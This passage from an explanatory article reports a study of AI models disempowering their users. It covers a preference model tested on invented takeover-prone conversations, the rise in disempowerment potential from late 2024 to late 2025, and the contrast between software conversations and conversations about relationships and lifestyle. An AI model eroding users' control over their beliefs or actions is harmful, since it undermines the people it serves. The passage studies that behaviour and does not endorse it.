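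The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to draw an assistant into taking over. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering replies appeared, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers do not attribute the increase to any one cause. Greater capability may have eroded users' control, since Anthropic released more capable models during that period, but the rise was gradual and the people giving ratings may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

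The comparison with terrain warnings is strongest for technical work, where people can often agree on the goal and test the result. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations, and less than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The grading scheme treats help with technical tasks as no threat to a user's control over their actions, and the study does not count lost skill as disempowerment unless it affects people's ability to see the world accurately or live by their values. It might therefore not count a programmer who could no longer repair the code an assistant had written, the kind of operator Bainbridge was worried about.
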